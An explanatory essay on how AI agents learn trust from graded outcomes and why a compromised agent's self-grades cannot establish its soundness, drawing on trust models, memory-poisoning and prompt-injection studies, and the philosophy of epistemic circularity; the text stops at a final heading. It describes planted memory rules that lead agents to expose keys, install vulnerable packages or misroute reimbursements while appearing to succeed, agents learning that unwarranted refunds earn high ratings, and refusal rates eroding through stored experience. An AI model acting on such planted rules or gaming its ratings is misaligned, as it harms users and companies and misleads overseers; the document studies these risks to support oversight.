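# Who judges whether a learning agent did well, and why a compromised agent cannot judge itself

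## How does an agent learn trust from its own outcomes?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. Some agents also adjust to their own history, and may go back to a website whose advice worked last time, avoid a tool that returned nonsense, or stop asking the user for permission in a kind of task that has gone well before. *Learned trust* is an agent's reliance on a source, a tool, another agent or itself that rises or falls with how past actions turned out. Something has to judge how those actions turned out, and if the agent does so itself, a fault in its judgment also affects the record that should have revealed the fault.

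The idea is much older than language models. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) treated trust as a judgment that an artificial agent could make from its experience of how others behaved. He represented it as a number, the agent's subjective probability that the other party will behave in a trustworthy way. The agent trusts the other party if the number is above an upper threshold, distrusts them if it is below a lower one, and does neither in between.

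An agent's trust value changes through a five-step loop. First, the agent acts. It then observes the *outcome*, meaning what happened in the world after the action, before anyone judges it. An *evaluator* (a person, a test, a measurement or a model) judges the outcome good or bad. The agent, or the system around it, uses this verdict to update the trust value. The agent then acts on the new value, and the loop repeats. For example, suppose a coding agent takes a fix from a forum post and the program stops crashing. If the verdict is "good", the agent will rely on that forum a little more next time.

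### The verdict is an interpretation

The third step is easy to miss because it seems automatic in simple cases, such as concluding that a fix was good because the program stopped crashing. But if the fix stopped the crash by switching off a security check, the same observation supports a different verdict.

Staab and Engel (2008) made this separation explicit in *Combining Cognitive with Computational Trust Reasoning*. They split the part of the loop that follows the action into monitoring, interpretation, computation and decision-making. Monitoring produces information that they call neutral. Only interpretation turns it into a positive or negative experience, and the computation uses only those experiences.

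A common way to interpret an outcome is to set targets for the agent in advance and count the outcome as good if it meets all of them. Staab and Engel list several cases that this handles badly. An agent can complete the task but also cause damage, so one action produces both a good experience and a bad one, and the damage may show only after the trust value has been updated. A failure can be excusable if the environment interfered, every comparable agent would have failed too, and this one did its best. Sometimes there is nothing to observe. For example, if a partner has promised to keep a secret and no leak comes to light, the partner may have kept the promise, or a leak may have gone unnoticed.

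Staab and Engel argue that trust amplifies itself, so even a few wrong interpretations can change how a whole system of trusting agents develops. In their view, such errors do not average out over a long record.

### The simplest update rule

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for rating traders on auction sites that is about as simple as a respectable rule can be:

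$$\text{trust} = \frac{1 + \text{good}}{2 + \text{good} + \text{bad}}$$

"Good" and "bad" count the verdicts so far. The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so with no record, trust is 1/2. Each verdict then updates the probability distribution over possible success rates (a beta distribution, hence the name), and the formula gives its mean. Seven good verdicts and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The formula is still in use and appears in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026).

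Suppose an agent has taken 20 actions, of which 10 were truly good. Correct verdicts give a trust score of 11/22, or 0.50. If the agent labels all 20 good, the score is 21/22, about 0.95, even though the actions and their outcomes are the same.

Inflated verdicts also make the trust estimate look more certain than correct verdicts do. The standard deviation of the distribution is about 0.10 with correct verdicts and about 0.04 with inflated ones, because the distribution is narrower when every action is recorded as a success. More data increases the error. After 200 actions with the same habits, correct verdicts still give a trust of 0.50, while inflated ones give more than 0.99. In general, if a share *p* of actions is truly good and the evaluator passes a share *m* of the bad ones as good, trust approaches *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*. If half the actions are good and the evaluator passes one in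 five of the bad ones, trust settles near 0.6, however long the agent runs.

Undoing the damage is slow, because trust that starts at 21/22 takes 20 recorded failures in a row to fall back to 0.50. Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor, which gives old verdicts less weight in case a trader's behavior changes. It would speed up recovery once the verdicts are right, but it doesn't help while they are still wrong.

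Other rules weigh good and bad outcomes unequally. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) describes one from Marsh in which optimists raise trust a lot after a good result and lower it a little after a bad one, and pessimists do the reverse. A pessimistic rule is a sensible precaution against an unreliable partner, but it doesn't protect against an evaluator that labels failures "good", because those failures never trigger the large drop in trust.

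The fifth step also affects which evidence comes in next. Marsh illustrates this with a tired wife who asks her husband to cook. If he agrees, her trust grows and she is more likely to ask again. If he refuses, she stops asking because she expects another refusal, and her trust falls further even though he hasn't refused again. An agent's trust in itself could plausibly have the opposite effect, because as it rises, the agent asks for help less often and fewer verdicts from other people enter its record.

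### Where such loops run now

One home for them is *stored experience*, the records of past tasks that an agent keeps and consults later. In the memory records that *The Envelope Layer* (2026) studied, each entry has a field for the outcome, with values such as success, failure or conflict. The same paper cites earlier work, *MemoryGraft*, on what this field can do: agents that learn from experience tend to repeat a retrieved pattern if the record calls it a success. There may be no explicit trust number in such a system, but the word "success" does the same job. (How much the quality of the verdicts matters here is a question for the next section.)

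Permission systems also record trust, and they do so explicitly. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that practitioner and governance frameworks commonly give an agent more autonomy after it performs well. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) has four levels of autonomy: the agent only drafts, acts after a human approves each draft, acts while a human spot-checks a sample, or acts freely and is audited afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might qualify leads on its own but only draft contract terms. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), agents whose reputation score exceeds a threshold can get standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks, and they lose those permissions if the score drops suddenly.

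*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes a readiness score as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with each input between 0 and 1, and maps the score to an authorization level from 0 to 5. The weights are design choices without empirical calibration, so they give only a rough sense of scale. If the 20-action record above supplied the trust value, calling every action good would add about 0.23 to a score that can only range from −0.2 to 0.8.

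Some designs stop an agent from raising its own trust level, but they don't settle who labels the outcomes that feed into that level. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a skill moves up only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, and it moves down automatically when quality drops. *The Agentic Company OS* bars agents from writing to the trust field but leaves open how outcomes should change the level.

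### Trust in others and trust in oneself

Marsh, Staab and Engel, and Jøsang and Ismail were all mainly concerned with one party's trust in another. A buyer who rates a seller has paid for the parcel and received it, so the rating comes from someone whose view of the outcome and interest in it are separate from the seller's. The buyer can still be wrong. Jøsang and Ismail say that a rating is subjective and that no objective reputation underlies it.

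Trust in oneself removes that separation. The record is about the agent's own decisions, and if the agent also grades them (a *self-grade*), the same judgment picks the action, rates the result and sets the level of trust for the next attempt. The beta rule cannot detect this. Jøsang and Ismail allow feedback from several parties to be added up only on the assumption that the opinions are independent, so that the same opinion does not count twice, but twenty self-grades from one faulty judgment are closer to a single opinion counted twenty times.

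Jøsang and Ismail describe an early eBay fraud in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by rating each other favorably. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

### What makes an agent compromised

Those men knew what they were doing, but an agent's verdicts can go wrong without any such intention. From here on, *compromised agent* means any agent whose judgment is distorted, whatever the cause. There are four causes to keep in mind.

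An agent can be compromised in four ways. The first is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or document and the model takes it for a command. The second is corrupted memory, in which false or hostile content sits in the files or records that the agent consults later. The third is faulty training, which can affect a model long before anyone uses it. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, points out that an attacker can poison training data and exploit the result years later. The fourth is undetected error, an ordinary mistake that requires no attacker and that an agent can build on when it learns from its own history.

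These causes overlap. A planted instruction becomes corrupted memory once the agent saves it, and a mistaken lesson in a memory file affects the agent much as a planted instruction does.

### How long a compromise lasts

Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when bad content reaches an agent's persistent memory. They show that a compromise can outlast the session in which it began. None followed an agent for weeks or months, so their results don't establish when a compromise would fade on its own.

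In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed agents running on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, to hostile web content and then gave them 20 rounds of unrelated, harmless tasks. In agents that keep only a rolling window of recent history, ordinary planted instructions disappeared once the window filled up, but instructions designed to persist were still there in every round. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, and only about 3% to 15% when it stored reflections or condensed lessons instead. Yang and colleagues don't accept condensing as a defense because the instructions that survive it can become standing rules. That seems right for a system with access to anything valuable, though the drop in successful attacks is substantial.

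In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which read and sometimes edit plain-text memory files. They found that untrusted outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its memory files, but this finding rests on preliminary trials for which they published no numbers. The main experiments started with a harmful rule already in a file. The rule told the agent to expose a private key, install a software package with known vulnerabilities, or recommend a particular credit card. The table gives averages over these three goals, with ten trials for each.

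| Model | Followed the rule, single session | Followed the rule, repeated sessions | Rule still in memory after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Ten trials per cell is few, and GPT-5.2's low figures partly reflect a failure to run the installation command rather than resistance to it. Opus never exposed the key and flagged that instruction as unsafe, but it left the rule in the file every time, where a later session on a weaker model would find it. GPT-5.2 did not recognize the package rule as hostile and moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace, which is arguably worse. In other trials, both GPT models often deleted the key-exposing rule and wrote a security rule in its place.

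Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and in 100% of the later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's own earlier work: the harmful code was already in an existing file, and the agent took this as evidence that the action was normal and treated the request with less suspicion.

In the third study, *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) got agents to save rules from outside content, which seems at first to contradict the finding about overwriting. But they explicitly asked the agent in the first session to adopt a workflow convention, a much more permissive setup than Gadgil and colleagues used. The two studies broadly agree on what happens once a rule is in memory. Across four combinations of agent and model, the saved rule redirected a later decision in 59% to 76% of cases. These percentages exclude cases where the rule was never saved, so they are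 not overall success rates for an attacker.

Wang and colleagues also found that in about 56% of cases the agent followed the planted rule, completed its assigned task and showed no visible sign of trouble. In their example, the agent delivers a complete expense summary that names the wrong company as the recipient of the reimbursement. An evaluator that checked only whether the summary was finished would label that outcome good, and trust in the agent's handling of expenses would go up.

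## Why does the loop need an evaluator?

An agent can avoid a bad evaluator by having none. It could store every task it has done without labelling any of them good or bad, then look up similar ones when a new task arrives, relying on the good examples to outweigh the bad. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with more selective ones.

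### Storing everything

The experiments used three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. A health-records agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient data (2,392 tasks). A driving agent plans a car's path over the next three seconds (2,000 tasks), and a plan succeeds if it stays close enough to the correct path. A security agent looks at network traffic and names the type of attack (1,200 tasks). Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples. For every new task, it retrieved the one to four most similar past cases and used them as examples.

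Xiong and colleagues then varied the rule for what entered memory after each task:

- *Fixed memory.* Nothing new goes in.
- *Store everything.* Every run goes in, right or wrong.
- *Model filter.* A language model decides whether the run is good enough to keep.
- *Strict filter.* Only runs that match the correct answer closely enough go in. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, but no people took part. They simulated the human by comparing each result with the answer key.

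The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Model filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything came last for all three agents, so they would have done at least as well by never learning from their own work. The gaps are small for the security agent. With 1,200 tasks, chance alone moves a score by about a point, so that agent's three lowest results are effectively the same.

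The strict filter performed best in every comparison, but its results are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how well a real reviewer would do, because a real reviewer makes mistakes and usually has no answer key.

The model filter nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy compared with fixed memory, but it left the driving agent worse off than if it had learned nothing. The driving agent's two filters ended up with almost the same number of records (1,161 and 1,178), so the 14-point gap between them comes from which runs they kept. The model filter's lenient instructions let a plan pass if the car moved forward, stayed in its lane and hit nothing, even if it strayed far from the correct path.

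The health-records agent's "model filter" was its own signal that it considered the task done, which is a poor self-grade. The agent kept roughly 1,780 new runs, but at 31% accuracy only about 750 of its answers can have been right, so well over half of the runs it kept were wrong. The filter still beat storing everything by 18 points, presumably because it screened out runs that had visibly failed. A weak evaluator can be much better than none, at least before stored self-grades start to inflate.

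### Why old errors spread

Language models tend to imitate the examples they are given. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this *experience-following* and also saw it in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Experience-following makes memory useful when the old answer was right. When the old answer was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and stores the new run, so the next similar task can retrieve two wrong examples. The problem gets worse as the memory grows, because a larger memory is more likely to contain a close match.

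Xiong and colleagues measured the damage by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but with correct plans in place of the agent's own past ones. The real agent fell further behind this error-free version during the run under both "store everything" and the model filter. It caught up under the strict filter and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples and stored no new ones, and performance still dropped within 500 tasks.

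An agent that deletes bad records later still needs an evaluator. One deletion rule drops a record once the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. This rule raised the security agent's score from 63.33% to 67.67% when the strict filter was the judge, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when the model filter was the judge, because the model filter's mistakes now also caused the rule to delete good examples.

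Many agents store written lessons instead of whole runs, which gives errors another way to persist. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson influences a run, the agent stores that run, and the agent later draws the same faulty lesson from it. Deleting the first lesson doesn't break the cycle, because the runs it influenced are still stored. The paper's evidence for the cycle is a set of associations between earlier and later lessons, which doesn't establish causation.

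Wang and colleagues' comparison of storage methods is firmer. In all four settings where they compared the two, agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it did better than agents that kept it. On a simulated household benchmark, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was only 3.3 points (96.0% against 92.7%). The discarding method still needs verdicts, because the agent keeps a record of which runs succeeded and draws patterns to copy from those and warnings from the rest.

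### Lessons drawn from luck

Even if an agent can tell success from failure perfectly, a single result is weak evidence about the decision behind it. A programmer who releases untested code may have no problems, while one who tests everything may still have a server outage. An agent that learns only from outcomes would draw the wrong lesson from both cases.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether this happens when agents write lessons for themselves. The experiment used 256 invented routine jobs, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each job had two interchangeable tools and a log showing that the better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent picked one of the tools, and the run either succeeded or hit a temporary error unrelated to the quality of the choice.

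A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with one prompt for successes and another for failures. A new session of the same model received the lesson, the log and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs when they had the lesson, and in 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced it. The log was the same in both cases. In one of the jobs, the better tool had worked 210 times out of 240, and the other had worked 145 times out of 240. Under the beta rule from the previous section, one more failure lowers trust in the better tool only from 0.872 to 0.868. Trust in the other tool is 0.603, so the failure is no reason to switch.

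Some of the switching is defensible. Half of the logs contained no statement that failures were independent, and in those jobs a recent error might have meant that the tool was still broken. The lesson effect was about 18 percentage points in those jobs and about 4 points in the jobs where the log described failures as independent. Only the switches in the second group are clear mistakes.

The models also differed a lot. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one example, Qwen's lesson was to try the other backup tool *in the same run* if the first one failed. In the next session, Qwen applied that lesson to its first choice in a new run.

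A lucky success did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is probably because the log contradicted the lucky result. Nakayashiki did not test agents without such a log, and many real agents don't have one.

The study's analysis was fixed in advance and its records are public, but AI models did most of the work, including the design and reviews, and no outside person has assessed the study.

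### Late faults and unclear causes

Results can also arrive too late. Staab and Engel note that damage may show only after the trust update, which matters most when an agent makes something once and then reuses it. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), tests this. An agent first got a harmless request, such as unpacking an archive file, and could write a small tool for the job. It then got a similar request with a possible trap, such as an archive built to write files outside the intended folder.

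A judge model rated the second run unsafe 65.5% of the time on average across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks. Depending on the model, the tool itself was unsafe in 24% to 48% of all cases, and in another 20% to 40% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

A vulnerable tool of this kind can do its first job well. If it unpacks 30 ordinary archives before it receives a hostile one, the beta rule gives it a trust of 31/32, or about 0.97, and each of the 30 verdicts fairly described what had happened so far.

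Even when a failure is obvious, the agent has to work out what caused it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed runs, without telling them that the runs had failed or why. The researchers read the resulting lessons by hand. In 24.6% to 53.2% of memory updates, depending on the model, the type of memory and the task, the agent blamed the wrong cause. For example, one agent on the wrong category page of a shop took the filters there as proof that it had reached the right page. In 19.7% to 43.8% of updates, the agent endorsed something that had contributed to the failure.

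Correct verdicts helped the agents less than one might expect. When the researchers showed them the official result of each task, the agents understood their failures better but improved little on new tasks. In four of five setups, agents given only lessons that a person had checked did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Learning from successful runs did help. An evaluator can stop an agent from learning something false, but a verdict of failure gives the agent little information about what would have worked.

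### When the verdict measures only success

An agent can learn something harmful from an accurate verdict if the verdict covers only whether the task got done. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience from harmless web and household tasks and then gave them harmful requests. Only the stored experience changed, not the models' weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents learned from the harmless tasks. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench are web tests, and SafeAgentBench is a household test.

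| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
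| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 figures went up, though some only by about two points. None of these models is still at the frontier, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

The content of stored experience seems to weaken a model's caution, rather than the longer prompt it creates. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without experience, 51% with it and 38% with the extra instructions. Zhao and colleagues argue that experience from harmless tasks contains many ways to get things done and almost nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of it at a time made GPT-4o even less safe.

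They also tried adding records of the agent refusing harmful requests. This held the attack rate down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

A coding agent showed a larger drop in refusals. Shao and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B learn from three rounds of a standard software repair test. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This is one agent on one model, but the change is too big to attribute to noise.

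In one case from the same study, someone other than the agent judged the agent's work. A simulated customer service agent, tested every 10 rounds, behaved well until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Nobody had tampered with the rating, and the customer really was pleased. But the rating didn't include the cost to the company, so a bad decision was recorded as a good one.

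Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the history, they never did. The histories were invented for the test, so these results are weak evidence of how often such patterns arise in practice. Telling the agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves only lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

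### Judging the result or judging the decision

Several of these problems come from judging the result. The evaluator could instead judge the decision, using only what the agent could have known at the time. In the refund case, it would check whether the company owed the customer a refund and ignore the later rating. An untested software release would count as a bad decision even if nothing broke.

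People also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call *outcome bias*, and Nakayashiki cites a 1988 paper by Baron and Hershey on it. His experiment also tested two ways of reducing it in models. One added three sentences to the lesson-writing prompt, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. This reduced how often the model chose the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same neutral prompt after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. The second changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

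Neither remedy worked for every model. With the three added sentences, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 12.5% to zero, but Mistral Large 4 rose from 16.9% to 18.4%.

A bigger reason for caution about these numbers is that every failure in the experiment was bad luck, so a model that had stopped learning from failures altogether would have scored perfectly. If a tool had really broken, its failures would have been the first sign, and the log would still have contained a recommendation to use it. Nakayashiki acknowledges that he did not test whether the remedies would also suppress learning from real faults.

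The main weakness of judging decisions is that it can't catch what nobody knew at the time. When the agent in the previous section followed a planted rule and named the wrong company in its expense summary, the decision was reasonable given what was in its memory. Someone would have to check where the money went to see that anything was wrong.

Judging a decision also takes more work than judging a result. To judge a result, the evaluator needs to see what happened and compare it with a standard. To judge a decision, it also has to know which options the agent had, how likely each was to work, and what information the agent was looking at.

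Judging results and judging decisions can make up for each other's weaknesses to some extent. Luck tends to average out over many runs, so a long series of results is much better evidence about a tool than a single result. Xiong and colleagues' deletion rule relies on this by waiting until a record has been used several times before dropping it. For a single or rare event, it is usually better to judge the decision. But averaging removes only luck, so the service agent's record would look better and better if it pleased a hundred customers with refunds they weren't owed.

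Judging the decision also requires knowing what information the agent had, and often the main source is the agent's own memory and its explanation of what it did. If someone has planted a rule in that memory, the explanation may be coherent and the decision may look sound.

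## Why can a compromised agent not clear itself?

Suppose an agent handles a company's expenses, and its owner suspects that someone has planted a false rule in the agent's memory. The agent has graded its last 200 actions and called nearly all of them good. These grades should not reassure the owner, because they come from the judgment the owner now doubts, and a compromised agent might well have given the same ones.

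### The argument step by step

1. A record is evidence that an agent is sound only if a compromised agent would be less likely to produce that record.
2. The record here consists of self-grades, and the agent's own judgment produces all of them.
3. If the agent is compromised, something has distorted its judgment.
4. The distortion may affect how the agent grades as well as how it acts, so the agent may call its bad actions good.
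5. A compromised agent may therefore be at least as likely as a sound one to produce a long run of good self-grades.
6. So good self-grades cannot, by themselves, establish that the agent is sound.

Asking the agent to recheck its grades doesn't help, because it would use the same judgment it used the first time. This is the *circularity* of relying on a faculty to establish that the same faculty is reliable.

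The agent can't use its own grades to show someone who doubts it that it is sound or that the grades are right, even though both may be true.

The most questionable step in the argument is the assumption that the distortion affects the agent's grading. A planted rule about reimbursements, for example, may not affect the agent's ability to notice that its code doesn't run. If the owner knew that the fault hadn't affected the grading, the grades would be useful evidence. But the agent can't establish that by grading more actions, so the owner has to learn it from another source.

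### The same argument in probabilities

Say the owner puts the chance of compromise at 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9. Let *c* be the chance that a compromised agent gets the verdict "good" on an action, and *s* the chance that a sound agent does. By Bayes' rule, the odds of compromise after *n* good verdicts in a row are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{c}{s}\right)^{n}$$

Each good verdict lowers the odds that the agent is compromised if *c* is smaller than *s*, leaves them unchanged if the two are equal, and raises them if *c* is larger. In the table, the sound agent's rate of "good" verdicts stays at 95% while the compromised agent's rate varies. The rates are invented for illustration.

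| Who grades | How often a compromised agent gets "good" | Chance of compromise after 20 good verdicts | Chance of compromise after one bad verdict instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 85% | 1.2% | 25% |
| The agent | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| The agent | 99% | 20% | 2.2% |
| An outside evaluator | 70% | 0.025% | 40% |

If sound and compromised agents both call 95% of their actions good, the chance that an agent is compromised stays at 10% no matter how many good grades it gives itself. If compromised agents call 99% of their actions good and sound agents still call 95% good, 20 good self-grades in a row double that chance, because about 82% of compromised agents would produce such a run, compared with 36% of sound ones.

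The outside evaluator helps a lot even though it passes 70% of a compromised agent's actions. A compromised agent would pass 20 such checks about once in 1,250 attempts, so 20 passes lower the chance that the agent is compromised to about 1 in 4,000.

The 85% row is a concession to self-grading. A compromised agent that does worse and partly notices it will give itself fewer good grades, and then a good record does count for something. But the same 20 good grades can leave the owner with a 1.2%, 10% or 20% chance of compromise, depending on which row applies, and the grades don't reveal the row. To find out, someone would have to take agents already known to be compromised and count how often they approve of their own actions. (The next section covers how lenient models are in practice.)

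All of this assumes that the verdicts are independent once we know whether the agent is sound or compromised. This is a strong assumption, and the result for the outside evaluator depends heavily on it. In the extreme case, the evaluator's first verdict determines the other 19. All 20 passes are then worth no more than one, and the chance of compromise falls only to 7.6%. In a milder case, one compromised agent in ten has a fault that this evaluator can't see. The chance then never drops below about 1.1%, however many checks the agent passes.

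### Why a good track record can be circular

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the ancient skeptics already knew this problem. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes whether or not he is.

The modern name comes from William Alston, who asked in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. But to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person has to look out of the window, look at a photograph, or read an instrument, all of which use the senses.

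The premises only report particular beliefs and whether they were true, but people have to rely on perception in practice to get them. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from the cruder kind, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. An agent's record of self-grades has the same structure. Anyone who accepts the entries is already relying on the agent's judgment, even though no entry states that this judgment is reliable.

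Alston was fairly relaxed about this. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies believing the tree is there, unless there is strong reason to think otherwise. Then people's perceptual beliefs are justified even before they have proved that their eyes work, and they can use those beliefs to support the claim that perception is reliable.

The owner of the expenses agent can't use this defense, because the owner does have a reason to think otherwise. Alston himself accepted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, since that person will doubt the premises too. He later pointed out, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its record can also show that it is. An argument that works equally well for good and bad sources doesn't help anyone tell them apart. This is the row in the table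 where both rates are 95%.

Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. Perception is plausibly basic for people, who have no other way to find out about their surroundings. But an AI agent's judgment isn't basic for its owner, who can look at the bank statement, so the owner can avoid the circularity. Alston adds that having someone else look out of the window hardly helps, because that person also relies on the senses. Asking a second session of the same model to check the first raises a similar worry.

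Other philosophers think Alston is too lenient about circular arguments. Richard Fumerton's *Metaepistemology and Skepticism* (1995), quoted in the encyclopedia, calls it pathetic to use perception to justify perception and concludes that any theory allowing this is probably false. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that Alston's view has worse consequences than even he thought.

### The fuel gauge that always agrees with itself

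In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who never checks whether her car's fuel gauge works. Titelbaum sets out Roxanne's reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two facts as she sees them, she infers that the gauge matched the tank this time. After many days she has many matches and no mismatches, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

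Roxanne's gauge works, but her procedure would have produced a perfect list even with a broken gauge, because she used the gauge for both sides of the comparison. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. An agent does the same if it decides from its own impression that a task went well, then counts the match between its grade and that impression as evidence that it grades accurately.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each step of Roxanne's reasoning uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider, because any theory permits bootstrapping if it allows a source to justify a person's beliefs before the person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. Titelbaum notes that Cohen supports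 this claim by working through a range of theories and has no general proof.

In Vogel's example, unlike Alston's, nobody has any doubts. Roxanne just doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable, and she still doesn't seem to learn anything from her list. This suggests that failing to persuade skeptics is not the only problem with circular evidence.

One remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. James Van Cleve objected in 2003 that this leads to skepticism, because knowledge of a source's reliability must itself come from a source that needs checking first, so nobody could ever start learning. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects instead that the remedy over-intellectualizes knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Markie and James Pryor think that circular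 arguments may fail only as a means of persuasion.

This dispute is still open, but the case against letting a compromised agent clear itself doesn't depend on it. The dispute concerns people with no particular reason to distrust a source, but the agent's owner has such a reason. Michael Bergmann, whom the encyclopedia also cites, argues that once someone has a reason to think a source unreliable, beliefs from that source can't remove the doubt, because the doubt has already undermined them. Frederick Schmitt, however, has argued that circular arguments can answer doubts about reliability.

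### Tests that cannot come out badly

Titelbaum thinks Roxanne's investigation fails because she knows in advance that it will never give her a reason to distrust the gauge. He holds that an investigation that cannot count against a conclusion cannot support it either. He calls hers a *no-lose investigation*, which he defines as one where the investigator starts without justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify the opposite, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true.

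His other example is a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests, or invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king has still learned nothing about the rumor, because he ordered the stories and would have heard much the same ones if the rumor were false.

Before running any check, the owner of an agent can therefore ask which result would count against the agent. If the owner asks "are you working properly?" and expects "yes" from sound and compromised agents alike, no result would. In the table, a bad verdict raises the estimated chance of compromise in every row where good verdicts lower it, and leaves it unchanged in the row where good verdicts have no effect.

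Titelbaum allows some exceptions, including memory loss. Someone who forgets a reason for doubt but remembers the evidence it undermined can end up justified without learning anything new. An agent whose memory loses a warning but keeps the good grades would be in much the same position. He also concedes that avoiding no-lose investigations requires accepting skepticism, giving up a standard principle about deduction, or moving towards the view that people can tell when they lack justification.

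### Dismissing a warning

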